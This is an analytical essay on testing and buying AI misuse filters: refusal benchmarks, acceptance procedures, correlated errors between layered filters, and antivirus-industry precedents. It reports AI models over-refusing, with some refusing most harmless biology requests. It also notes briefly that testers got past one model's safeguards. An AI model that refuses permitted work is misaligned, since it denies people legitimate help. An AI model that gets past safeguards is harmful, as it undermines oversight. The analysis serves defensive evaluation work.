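Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the wording of a request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because it would also appear if some developers were stricter than others overall. The systems also refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, which is better evidence, since a filter that accurately detected biological hazards should do the opposite. But the team made the cases deliberately misleading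 by choosing routine tasks with alarming words and writing hazardous ones without them, so the rates don't estimate how often a working biologist would be refused.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) controls the wording more tightly. It uses 47 sets of three prompts, and the prompts in each set ask for the same kind of protein-design work on different targets: a harmless human protein, a target from a pathogen that needs careful handling, and either a toxin or a target from a pathogen under the strictest controls. If a model answers the first prompt but refuses the third, the target must have caused the refusal.

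Each of 19 models gets a score called Youden's J, which is its detection rate minus its false-positive rate. The detection rate here is the share of prompts in the most dangerous group that the model refused. A perfect filter scores 1, and one that flags at random scores 0.

| Model | All prompts refused | Harmless targets refused | Most dangerous targets refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
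| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |

Total refusals are a poor way to rank these models, because they include refusals of harmless requests. Kimi K2.6 refuses the most, but it hardly distinguishes a human protein from a toxin. Opus 4.7 would rank above Opus 4.6 only because it refused more than twice as many harmless requests, since Opus 4.6 already refused all the dangerous ones.

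Weidener and colleagues are right that a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety, but J gives the two error rates equal weight, which makes little sense when harmful requests are rare. A filter with 95% detection and 5% false positives has a J of 0.90, while one with 85% detection and 0.1% false positives has a J of 0.85. In a million conversations, 10 of them harmful, the first filter would catch about one more harmful conversation and raise about 49,000 more false alarms. Few developers would use it to block answers, unless that one conversation could lead to a catastrophe.

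J also depends on which requests count as harmful. RefusalBench includes a separate set of 15 requests with an openly harmful aim. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of those and 17% of the requests in the most dangerous group of the main test, so its J is 0.92 when calculated with the first set and 0.13 with the second.

The two benchmarks even disagree about one type of request. RefusalBench counts it as correct to refuse a request to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. BioSecBench-Refusal lists designing binders for a snake toxin as routine, because antivenom developers do it. A filter built to match one benchmark would lose marks on the other, so the supplier and the developer have to agree on what counts as a hazard before any score means much.

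### Separating the filter from the model

All three benchmarks mostly test complete services, in which a request may pass through a filter, a model trained to refuse, and another filter on the way out. The tester sees only whether an answer arrives. If a filter blocks a share *F* of the harmful requests and the model refuses a share *m* of those that get past it, the service refuses a share *F* + (1 − *F*)*m*. The service therefore refuses 95% if the filter catches 90% and the model refuses half of the rest, but also if the filter catches only half and the model refuses 90% of the rest. If someone bought the weaker filter because of that 95% and put it in front of a more compliant model, the new service would refuse less than 95% of harmful requests.

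Results for the same model can also differ greatly between tests. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything in RefusalBench but fewer than 30% of the hazardous prompts in BioTIER. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the harmless requests in RefusalBench and 21% of those in BioTIER. Differences between the prompts may explain the gap for Opus, but they are less likely to fully explain Kimi's. The instructions that accompanied each request or the service that ran the model may have contributed to Kimi's gap.

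Weidener and colleagues conclude that their figures describe the whole route by which a customer reaches the model and cannot be credited to the model alone. In their test, 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy as the reason, which looks more like a filter with stock replies than a model considering each case. SecureBio and Wintermute and colleagues separate out the API blocks, which partly isolates the filter's effect. But once a filter has blocked a request, the test can't show whether the model would have refused it anyway.

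A buyer can learn more than an outside researcher by asking for the filter's score on every test case. The scores show what the filter would catch at any threshold, regardless of which model it is used with. The buyer should then run the complete service on the same cases, once with the filter on and once with it off. The difference is what the filter adds, and it may be small if the model already refuses most of what the filter catches. In this second test, the buyer also has to account for questions that the filter sends to a weaker model, as Anthropic's does with some questions to Fable 5. A benchmark that checks only whether the question was answered may record a miss even though the filter worked as intended.

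### An acceptance procedure

No standard procedure exists for accepting a filter. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report for GovAI by Sudarshan and Righetti, finds no agreed way to judge whether a developer's safeguards work. It recommends shared benchmarks with results for each category of risk, false-positive rates on harmless prompts, and a separate assessment for each major way a company offers a model. A buyer could require all of this in a contract for a single filter.

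Before testing begins, the supplier and the developer should fix the hazard definition, the threshold and the pass marks in writing. Otherwise a supplier could quote its detection rate at a low threshold and its false-positive rate at a high one. The test then needs three sets of cases:

| Cases | Who provides them | Number | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | The developer | 30,000 | With 30 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.07–0.14% |
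| Harmless specialist work | People who do that work | 300 per field | With no false alarms, a rate of at most 1% in that field |
| Harmful requests | Specialists, who keep them hidden | 60 per theme | With no misses, a detection rate of at least 95% in that theme |

The middle set is needed because a filter can have a low average false-positive rate and still be useless to the people it affects most. If biologists hold 1% of all conversations and the filter wrongly flags 8% of theirs, this adds only 0.08 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, so the filter could still pass a limit of 0.1%. Ordinary conversations should also come from several weeks, because news events set off some of the nuclear classifier's false alarms.

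The developer can keep these conversations from the supplier by running the filter on its own machines, having its own staff read the flagged conversations and reporting only the totals. A supplier that distrusts the totals can ask for the same test on a public collection such as WildChat. Sixty harmful requests per theme is a demanding target, because a definition with 20 themes would need 1,200, three times as many as BioTIER has. A buyer with less money could use all sixty only for the few themes where missing a harmful request would be worst.

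**Labels.** At least two experts should label each case without seeing each other's verdict, and the tester should publish how often they agreed. In a test of 3,000 harmless cases that allows no errors, a single wrongly labelled case would make a perfect filter fail. OpenZeppelin's four corrections to EVMbench suggest that such errors are common even in careful work. Cases on which the experts disagree are better kept in a separate set, which can't count towards a pass or a failure but shows the developer which of them the filter blocks. Dropping them altogether would also avoid labelling errors, but it would remove most dual-use requests and make the test too easy, which seems to have happened with the nuclear prompts.

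**Secrecy.** The supplier must not see the harmful requests, or it could train the filter on them. SecureBio keeps some of its test tasks private and regularly checks whether models do worse on those than on the ones it has shared. It puts marker strings into its tests to detect leaks, and it gives companies only summary scores. The companies may not train on any part of its tests. A supplier needs to know what to fix after a failure, so the test's holder could name the weak theme and provide a few new examples without revealing the originals.

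Repeated attempts make a test less reliable, even if its cases stay secret. If a filter that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the supplier submits 20 slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The contract should limit the number of attempts, and the holder of the test cases should replace some of them after each attempt.

A separate team should then try to get harmful answers past the filter. The supplier's own staff know its weak points but have little reason to embarrass their employer by exposing them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that such tests match the attacker the safeguard is meant to stop, and that reports state which safeguards were on and how much effort the testers could put in. It mentions a test in which specialists at the UK AI Security Institute got past GPT-5.5's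 safeguards on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had provided.

The useful result of an attack test is how much skilled work the attackers needed to get past the filter. The test can't give a detection rate, because attackers pick cases they think will succeed. If a capable team fails after 200 hours, the buyer knows only that the filter withstood that team for that long, but still learns more than from testing another thousand plain requests.

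**Retesting.** Any change to the filter, its threshold or the model behind it can alter the result, so whoever holds the hidden test should repeat at least part of it after each change. They should also run unannounced tests at intervals, since SecureBio discovered the shifts in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 only by testing them again. Weekly tests would be practical, because a full run of BioTIER takes 5,420 requests, a trivial number for a large service. The weekly tests should use a small, changing share of the hidden cases, so that the rest remain unused for the next major version.

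### Who could hold the hidden test, and who would pay

The holder needs expertise in the hazard and a secure place to keep dangerous material, and it shouldn't sell filters. Few organisations meet all three conditions. In biology, SecureBio comes closest. But if it also wrote the hazard definition, a good score would show only that the filter matches SecureBio's judgments, so other experts should label at least some of the cases. For nuclear weapons, a government agency such as the NNSA is the only realistic choice. Dragos presumably has excellent material on industrial control, but it might want to supply the filter itself. Secrecy matters less for smart contracts, because each new theft provides a test case that no earlier filter could have been trained on.

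Secrecy also depends on where the test runs. If the holder sends its prompts to a developer's service, the developer could keep them. OpenAI says it has given outside assessors access without data retention where they needed it. A supplier could instead give the holder the filter's weights to run on the holder's own computers, which would better protect the prompts but expose the filter.

Developers already pay for outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, accepts no money for other work and discloses which work was paid for. Several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER, but Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no part in its design and did not see the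 manuscript before submission.

Control over publication may matter more than payment. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. SecureBio lets developers ask it to remove business secrets but does not let them hide unfavourable results. These terms could conflict when a result is unfavourable, so a contract for testing filters should specify beforehand what may be published. For example, it could let the holder of the test cases publish the pass or fail result and the error rates, whatever they are, while keeping the cases secret.

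It is reasonable for the developer to pay for testing when it buys the filter, because it wants to know if the filter is bad. Once it has told the public that the filter protects them, it has little to gain from a harsh retest. The supplier is a worse choice at both stages, since it could look for the most lenient tester. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. A fund would stop any one company from punishing a tester by withdrawing its fee, but the companies together would still control the money. They could reduce that control by committing several years' payments in advance and letting the tester be chosen by a board on which neither developers nor filter suppliers have a majority.

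## Why several filters can miss the same thing

A developer can add a second filter from a different supplier and block a request if either filter flags it. A harmful request then gets through only if both filters miss it. If each filter misses 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get through. But filters with correlated errors make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce, so more than 1% will get through and the second filter adds less protection than its own test results suggest.

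### What a second filter adds

If two filters have miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a harmful request is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The first part is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is what the correlation adds. If each filter misses 10% of harmful requests, the share that both miss is 1% when *r* is 0, 5.5% when *r* is 0.5, and 10% when *r* is 1. Out of 100 harmful requests, a single filter would let 10 through. Adding a second filter would reduce that to 1 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but only to 5 or 6 if *r* were 0.5.

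A buyer can't tell from separate test results whether two filters' errors are independent or shared. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases. If the worse checker also makes every error the better one makes, both are wrong on 5%, ten times as many.

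The second filter also adds false alarms. When either filter can block a request, the combined false-positive rate is the sum of the two rates minus the share of harmless cases that both flag. Two filters with unrelated false-positive rates of 0.1% would flag about 2,000 of every million harmless turns, compared with 1,000 for one filter. If their false alarms had a correlation of 0.5, the total would be about 1,500. Overlap therefore reduces both the number of harmful requests a second filter adds to the catch and the number of false alarms it adds. A developer could instead block only when both filters flag a request. This would nearly eliminate unrelated false alarms, but two unrelated filters with 10% miss rates would then let 19% of harmful requests through.

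Adding up separately measured rates can also give the wrong answer. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) placed seven safeguards around older open models. They estimated from the separate results that the whole stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. One possible reason is that some safeguards change the text that later ones read. No company would accept either figure, but the gap is a good reason to test the complete stack before using it.

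### Independent teams, similar mistakes

Engineers who build safety-critical software sometimes have several teams write the same program, then take a vote among the programs' outputs. This works best if separate teams make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

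Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. The shared faults that the researchers had analysed involved programs from both universities, so the two groups of students did not simply make different sets of mistakes.

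Four programmers made the same mathematical mistake. They assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain such faults. They limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not claim that multiple versions never help. Still, biologists at rival suppliers could overlook the same danger because they learned the subject from the same textbooks.

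Some requests may also be hard for every filter to catch. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, how readily the unprotected model answered a request accounted for 71% of the overlap between safeguards, excluding pairs that included the guard model. Choosing a different supplier would do little to reduce this kind of overlap.

The evidence from antivirus products is more favourable. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) examined how much detection improves when a user combines two products. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) extended the analysis to larger combinations. The data covered 1,599 malicious files that decoy computers had collected in 2008. The researchers submitted each file to 32 antivirus engines every day for up to 30 days, and no engine caught every file every day.

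Bishop and colleagues dropped the six worst engines, so that poor products would not exaggerate the benefit of combining engines, and examined every combination of the other 26. Of the 325 possible pairs, 80 (25%) missed nothing. The share rose to 52% for groups of three and 87% for groups of five. But on at least one occasion, 14 engines missed the same file on the same day. Each engine missed fewer than 10% of the files overall. Even if every engine had missed 10%, there would have been a less than 1 in 200 chance of such an event anywhere in the data if their errors were independent.

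Combining engines clearly helped, but the study used only malicious files, so it couldn't measure how many more false alarms the combinations would raise. Many of the files may also have been altered copies of the same program, in which case the 1,599 files provide less evidence than 1,599 distinct programs would.

### What filters have in common

Filters for AI conversations may have more in common than antivirus engines do, including their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 85.3% of the full test set but only 33.8% of the new prompts that did not come from public datasets. The new prompts may have been harder, but such a large drop suggests that the model had learned the public examples better than the hazards they were meant to represent. Two filters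 trained on the same public examples could both score well on public tests and still miss the same new prompts.

Filters can also share a base model, the general model that a supplier adapts into a classifier. According to *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), one version of Aegis, Nvidia's guard, comes from Meta's Llama 3, the same family as Meta's own Llama Guard 3. A developer that used both would have filters from two companies built on closely related models.

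Many suppliers use a language model to write training examples because real ones are scarce or dangerous. If two suppliers use the same model, their training sets may lack the same kinds of example, including any that the model refuses to write.

A shared hazard definition is probably the most direct cause of shared misses. If it leaves out a topic, filters built from it are likely to let that topic through, even if they differ in every other way. Such an omission might explain why most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered every prompt on one theme. Two suppliers with separate definitions could still make the same omission, but they might also notice different things.

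Even models with no known connection often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a separate set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for those connections. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

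Random choice is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people taking the same test would also tend to choose them. But the effect of accuracy suggests that better models may not solve the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Developers have since released much stronger models than those in either study. Filters built on them should make fewer mistakes, but they may have a larger proportion of the remaining mistakes in common.

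### Copied verdicts

Suppliers can also end up making the same errors by copying each other. In 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky took 20 harmless files, deliberately made its own product flag ten of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many companies' engines and shares them with those companies. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files, according to *On the way to better testing* (2010), a post on Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist. A German computer magazine had earlier done the same with one harmless file, which more than 20 scanners eventually flagged.

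Kaspersky acknowledged that overcautious detection rules, rather than copying, probably explained some of the results. Its post gives no results for the ten files it had not falsely flagged, which would have shown how many false alarms arose without any example to copy. In WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), the rival company ESET also objected that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that one had labelled them merely suspicious. These objections make copying look less widespread than the figure of 14 suggests, but they don't explain the whole result. ESET also mentioned a report that at least two products later flagged a trivial program made with the same software tools, so the false detections may have spread to files that Kaspersky had never touched.

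Kaspersky blamed the way reviewers tested antivirus products. Reviewers could not check hundreds of thousands of files by hand, so they counted many as malicious because other scanners had flagged them. A company that correctly passed a harmless file could lose marks, which gave it a reason to copy its competitors.

The same could happen to AI filters if testers label cases by a vote of existing guard models, or if suppliers train on each other's verdicts. Fourteen filters that copied one verdict provide no more evidence than the filter they copied. A supplier should therefore tell buyers whether it used other filters' verdicts.

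### One supplier for every developer

If every developer used the same specialist filter, its mistakes would appear in every product. Kim and colleagues studied a similar problem in hiring by simulating companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 companies ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the companies used one model's ranking, 75% would get none, because every company would choose the same quarter. Similarly, if a shared filter wrongly blocked a biologist's work, the biologist could not get help by switching to another developer.

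If one product uses two filters that make different mistakes, each can catch harmful requests that the other misses. Filters in competing products do not provide this protection, because a person refused by one product can try another. If ten developers had filters with 10% miss rates and unrelated mistakes, about 65% of harmful requests would get past at least one filter, whereas a shared filter with the same miss rate would let through 10%. A good shared filter could therefore be safer than ten different ones of the same quality. But any request it missed would reach every developer's model, including the most capable one.

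Separate suppliers can still cooperate when they discover a gap their filters share. In 2025, a group led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that several tools for screening DNA-synthesis orders shared a gap. The group had told the tools' makers and biosecurity experts in confidence before publishing, and worked with the makers on patches. It left the most sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which decides who may see it. The patches greatly improved detection but did not close the gap completely. The makers did this work without merging their tools, so AI developers can have coordinated repairs without relying on a single filter.

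### One good filter or several weaker ones

A developer may do better to spend its money on one good filter than on several weaker ones. The table uses illustrative figures to compare four arrangements on a million turns, 100 of them harmful. The good filter misses 3% of harmful turns, and the weaker ones each miss 20%. Every filter has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and each correlation applies to both misses and false alarms.

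| Arrangement | Harmful turns missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One good filter | 3 | 1,000 |
| Two weaker filters, unrelated errors | 4 | 2,000 |
| Two weaker filters, correlation of 0.4 | 10 | 1,600 |
| One good and one weaker filter, correlation of 0.2 | 2 | 1,800 |

The good filter beats the two weaker ones even if their errors are unrelated. Adding a weaker filter to it catches one more harmful turn but raises 800 more false alarms. Before buying the second filter, the developer should check how many more harmful turns the good filter would catch on its own if its threshold were lowered enough to produce the same 800 extra false alarms. If it would also catch one more, the second filter isn't worth buying.

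Correlations of this size seem realistic, though the available evidence comes from language models doing other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A panel of *k* judges with average correlation *r* is equivalent to about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, which here gives 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

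The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. These results only partly support buying one good filter. Weaker judges can outvote the best one in a majority vote, but when each filter can block a request alone, one filter's detection still counts if the others disagree. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

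Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families helped only a little. They tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activations. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it didn't fall at all. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so whether two models come from different families is a poor guide to how much a second filter will add.

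A second filter may be more useful if it works by a different method from the first. In biology, for example, a classifier that reads conversations and a tool that looks up sequences in a confidential list use different information. The lookup tool could catch a dangerous sequence in an ordinary-sounding request, and the classifier could catch a harmful plan that contains no sequence. This pair seems more promising than two text classifiers from different companies, but a buyer should still test it.

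### Measuring overlap before buying

A buyer that already has one filter mainly needs to know what share of that filter's misses a second one would catch. If the first filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the second catches 40% of those, the combined miss rate is 6%. Gorbett and colleagues use a similar measure, and in their tests the second model exposed about 40% of the better model's errors.

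To measure how often a new filter catches what an existing one misses, whoever holds the hidden test cases can run the existing filter on them, then run the new filter on the misses. The new filter should run at the threshold it would have in service. The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of misses than on the total number of cases. If the existing filter misses 30 of 300 harmful requests and the new one catches 12 of those, the true share it would catch could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. With only 60 cases, the existing filter would miss about six, too few for a useful estimate.

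The buyer should then run both filters on the same ordinary conversations and count the harmless ones that only the second flags. Dividing these extra false alarms by the extra harmful requests caught, with both scaled to the same amount of traffic, gives the number of false alarms per additional catch. In a million turns with 100 harmful ones, a second filter that caught four more harmful turns and raised 800 more false alarms would add 200 false alarms per additional catch. The buyer can compare that ratio with the one from lowering the first filter's threshold.

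Some experts should write test cases without seeing either supplier's definition. If every case is based on the definition that the suppliers used, and that definition leaves out a topic, the test will leave it out too and miss the most important shared gap. It would also be better to calculate the overlap both for each theme and for the whole set.

Experts should also recheck the label of every case that both filters miss, because a mislabelled harmless request will look like a shared gap.

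Live traffic can reveal some of each filter's mistakes. The developer can run the new filter without letting it block anything and have reviewers read the conversations on which the two filters disagree. This won't reveal harmful requests that both filters pass, because the filters agree on those just as they do on harmless requests that both correctly pass.

Comparing filters in pairs doesn't show how often three or more will all miss the same request. Suppose that each of three filters misses 50 of 100 harmful requests, and that any two of them both miss 25, as expected if their errors were unrelated. All three might miss the same 25 requests, or there might be no request that all three miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, in general, correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models fail together. In Chen's test of 67 models on 330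 mathematics problems, all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with 2.3% predicted from the pairs. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, but even the lower end of its uncertainty range, 3.0%, is above the prediction. A buyer that plans to use three filters should therefore run all three on the same harmful requests and count how many get past every one.

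## What the antivirus industry shows

Antivirus companies have spent decades selling software that looks for danger in other people's systems, which is roughly what a supplier of specialist filters would sell. They have tried licensing, shared databases, independent testing and near-instant updates, and some of their failures are well documented.

### From signatures to behaviour

A traditional antivirus program compares files with a list of signatures, patterns that identify known malicious software (malware). To make the simplest kind, an analyst calculates a malware file's hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and adds the hash, the file's size and a name for the malware to a database. According to ClamAV's *File hash signatures*, part of the manual for a free antivirus program, the scanner loads its databases each time it starts. A vendor can therefore protect its customers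 against new malware by sending them a small data file, without changing the program.

Hash signatures almost never flag a harmless file, but they stop matching as soon as one byte of the malware changes, so every altered copy needs a new signature. ClamAV also accepts signatures that match a particular sequence of bytes inside a file, and these can still work when other parts of the file change. An analyst needs a sample to write either kind, so neither protects the first victims of new malware.

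Vendors turned to behavioural detection to catch malware that nobody has analysed yet. The software monitors programs for suspicious combinations of actions. Many products also send data to the vendor's servers (the "cloud"), which have more computing power and receive reports from many customers at once. When VirusTotal (2017) added the US company Webroot's scanner, Webroot promoted its approach by contrasting real-time monitoring with static signatures.

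CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a similar system. The company, which mainly protects large organisations, uses data from its customers' machines and its own analysts' findings to improve the detection models it installs on those machines. The supplier of an AI filter could not learn this way from what it screens if the developer kept all conversations in-house.

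### Engines inside other companies' products

The engine is the part of an antivirus program that examines files and identifies malicious ones, and many vendors license it from a competitor. Of the 25 companies on AV-Comparatives' *List of Consumer AV Vendors (PC)*, ten use another company's engine. Five of them use Bitdefender's, which also sells its own antivirus program. AV-Comparatives' *List of Enterprise AV Vendors (PC)* names 37 suppliers to businesses. Eleven of these use an outside engine, and nine of the 11 use Bitdefender's, including the network equipment maker Cisco.

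The antivirus industry is the closest precedent for a trained filter that an AI developer installs on its own machines. It shows that a specialist can build a business supplying detection to other companies, even competitors. It also shows how such a market can concentrate. A company that bought security products from Cisco and Trellix, hoping for two independent checks, would have Bitdefender's engine in both.

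A licensed engine can greatly improve an antivirus product's protection. In October 2017, the German laboratory AV-TEST tested one product from the Chinese company Qihoo 360 in two configurations. The product scored 1 out of 6 for protection with its default engine and 4 with engines from Avira and Bitdefender. Its marks for performance and usability stayed the same. This was one product in one round of tests, so other licensed engines may add much less.

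### VirusTotal and its 2016 rules

VirusTotal, the file-scanning website where Kaspersky planted its false detections, has depended since its launch in 2004 on an exchange in which users get the scanners' verdicts and antivirus companies get new malware samples.

The Register (2016) reported that a growing number of security start-ups were using VirusTotal's data without contributing. In Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*, an executive at the antivirus company Trend Micro complained that some small firms relied on other companies' research by using the data in place of their own signatures. Trend Micro competed with these firms, so it had an interest in cutting them off, but such free-riding would also leave fewer companies doing the research.

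VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) announced that scanner companies would now have to contribute their scanners to the public site if they wanted to receive other scanners' results automatically. New scanners would also need a certificate or review from an independent tester that follows the practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body.

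In the same post, VirusTotal repeated its older rule that antivirus vendors should not copy each other's detections without checking them. It also repeated that nobody should use the results to rank products, because some engines have features that may not work on the site. A filter that normally reads a whole conversation would have the same problem if a shared service showed it only one message.

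The new conditions restricted verdicts but not samples. Palo Alto Networks (2016), a security company that subscribed to the service, told its customers that it would still receive every file and did not depend on other companies' verdicts. New contributors also joined, including the security company Cybereason, whose machine-learning engine VirusTotal (2017) added in November 2017 with a review by the British testing firm SE Labs. The rules may have encouraged this, though a young company also gains publicity from appearing beside established ones.

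### Who tests the products and who pays

AV-TEST and its Austrian counterpart, AV-Comparatives, regularly publish comparisons of antivirus products. In AMTSO's *Interview with Maik Morgenstern at AV-Test*, AV-TEST's technology chief describes the laboratory's methods. Its staff collect malware by searching the web, exchanging data with other organisations and running decoy computers that attract attackers. They choose the most important samples using data on how common each threat is, then test every product against the same cases on identical hardware. Afterwards they give vendors the samples and log files needed to repeat the test and dispute a result.

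Vendors provide some of the money for the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives. Its *Funding* says the laboratory also receives subsidies from the European Union, the regional government of Tyrol and universities, and carries out commissioned tests. Vendors can enter its main public tests for free, but can pay for detailed feedback and for the right to print its logo. AV-Comparatives' *Fee structure* says the fees, which began in 2008, have no influence on the results. That may well be true, but a vendor with a poor result has no use for the logo, so the laboratory earns more when more products do well.

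According to SE Labs' *Public and private testing*, vendors in a group test must agree to publication before it starts, because only one of them can come top. But a vendor that pays for a report on its product alone can decide whether to publish after seeing the result. Someone who reads ten good reports of this kind can't tell how many bad ones stayed private. A buyer of AI filters should therefore give little weight to a single-product report unless the supplier committed to publishing it in advance.

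AMTSO's standard for testers lets vendors see the test plan beforehand, bars the tester from changing it later, and lets vendors comment on how the test went. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Consumer Assessment and Certification* (2026) is the public record of one such test, run by another laboratory, MRG Effitas. The laboratory posted its plan on March 6, tested eight products, and took comments until April 22. Only two of the eight vendors chose the formal status of participant, which gives a vendor guaranteed rights in exchange for certain assurances.

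Critics have suspected AMTSO of serving vendors' interests because vendors are also members and outnumber the testers. The testing firm NSS Labs sued AMTSO, then dropped the case, TechTarget reported. In *AMTSO rejects baseless allegations*, Batchelder, AMTSO's president at the time, replied that testers and vendors had written the standard together, and that a tester who gives information to only some vendors must disclose it. *Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization Policy Regarding Classes of Member* (2023) separates testers from other members to balance their votes. But companies choose their own class, and one that earns nothing from testing can still register as a tester if it gives a reason.

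### How vendors tuned products to the tests

In 2015, Qihoo 360 sent testers a version of its product that used Bitdefender's engine, but gave customers a version that used Qihoo's own engine, with Bitdefender's switched off. The tests therefore measured protection that most users did not have. *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (The Register, 2015) reports that three laboratories withdrew Qihoo's certificates for the year and said the customers' version gave considerably less protection and was more likely to raise false alarms.

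A week later the laboratories caught another Chinese company, Tencent, cheating in a subtler way. AV-TEST had noticed that Tencent's product was suddenly slowing computers down less. iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* reports that the product recognised by name exactly the programs AV-TEST used to measure speed, and skipped its checks on them. Tencent had extended the list each month to match the next test. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, the product slowed down considerably. In a joint statement, which appears in Graham Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (2015), the laboratories warned that such shortcuts could even weaken protection.

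Vendors can also exploit the scoring without breaking any rule. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs a yearly test in which it imitates the methods of real attackers and records what each product detects. In 2024 it added harmless background activity to make the test more realistic. Some vendors responded with settings that raised an alert for all kinds of harmless activity, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025). Those settings improved the detection rate but would have overwhelmed a real security team with alerts.

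The number of participants in MITRE's evaluations fell from 30 in 2022 to 11 in 2025, when the average detection rate was almost 100%. In 2024, two-thirds of the participants had detected less than half of the attack steps, and products can't have improved that much in a year. The weaker participants had left, and MITRE imitates different attackers each time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks also withdrew, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. MITRE's technology chief conceded that the test may have become too hard, and that a forum where vendors helped set its aims had lapsed. A voluntary test needs the vendors' cooperation, but its average score means little if they can leave whenever they expect to do badly.

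### When Microsoft built protection into Windows

Microsoft was a strong competitor to the antivirus companies because it controls Windows and can give protection away. It has included a full antivirus program in Windows since Windows 8 in 2012, but outside products are still common. AV-Comparatives' *Summary Report 2025* (2025) reviews Microsoft Defender Antivirus alongside 18 others, and AAP (2026) reported a test of 20 home products between February and May 2026.

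These numbers make the market look more diverse than it is. Seven of the 18 outside products use another company's engine, according to AV-Comparatives' list. Gen Digital now owns four of the 18 brands (Avast, AVG, Avira and Norton). AV-Comparatives says the market has been consolidating, as some vendors closed, some sold themselves to competitors and others gave up their own engines.

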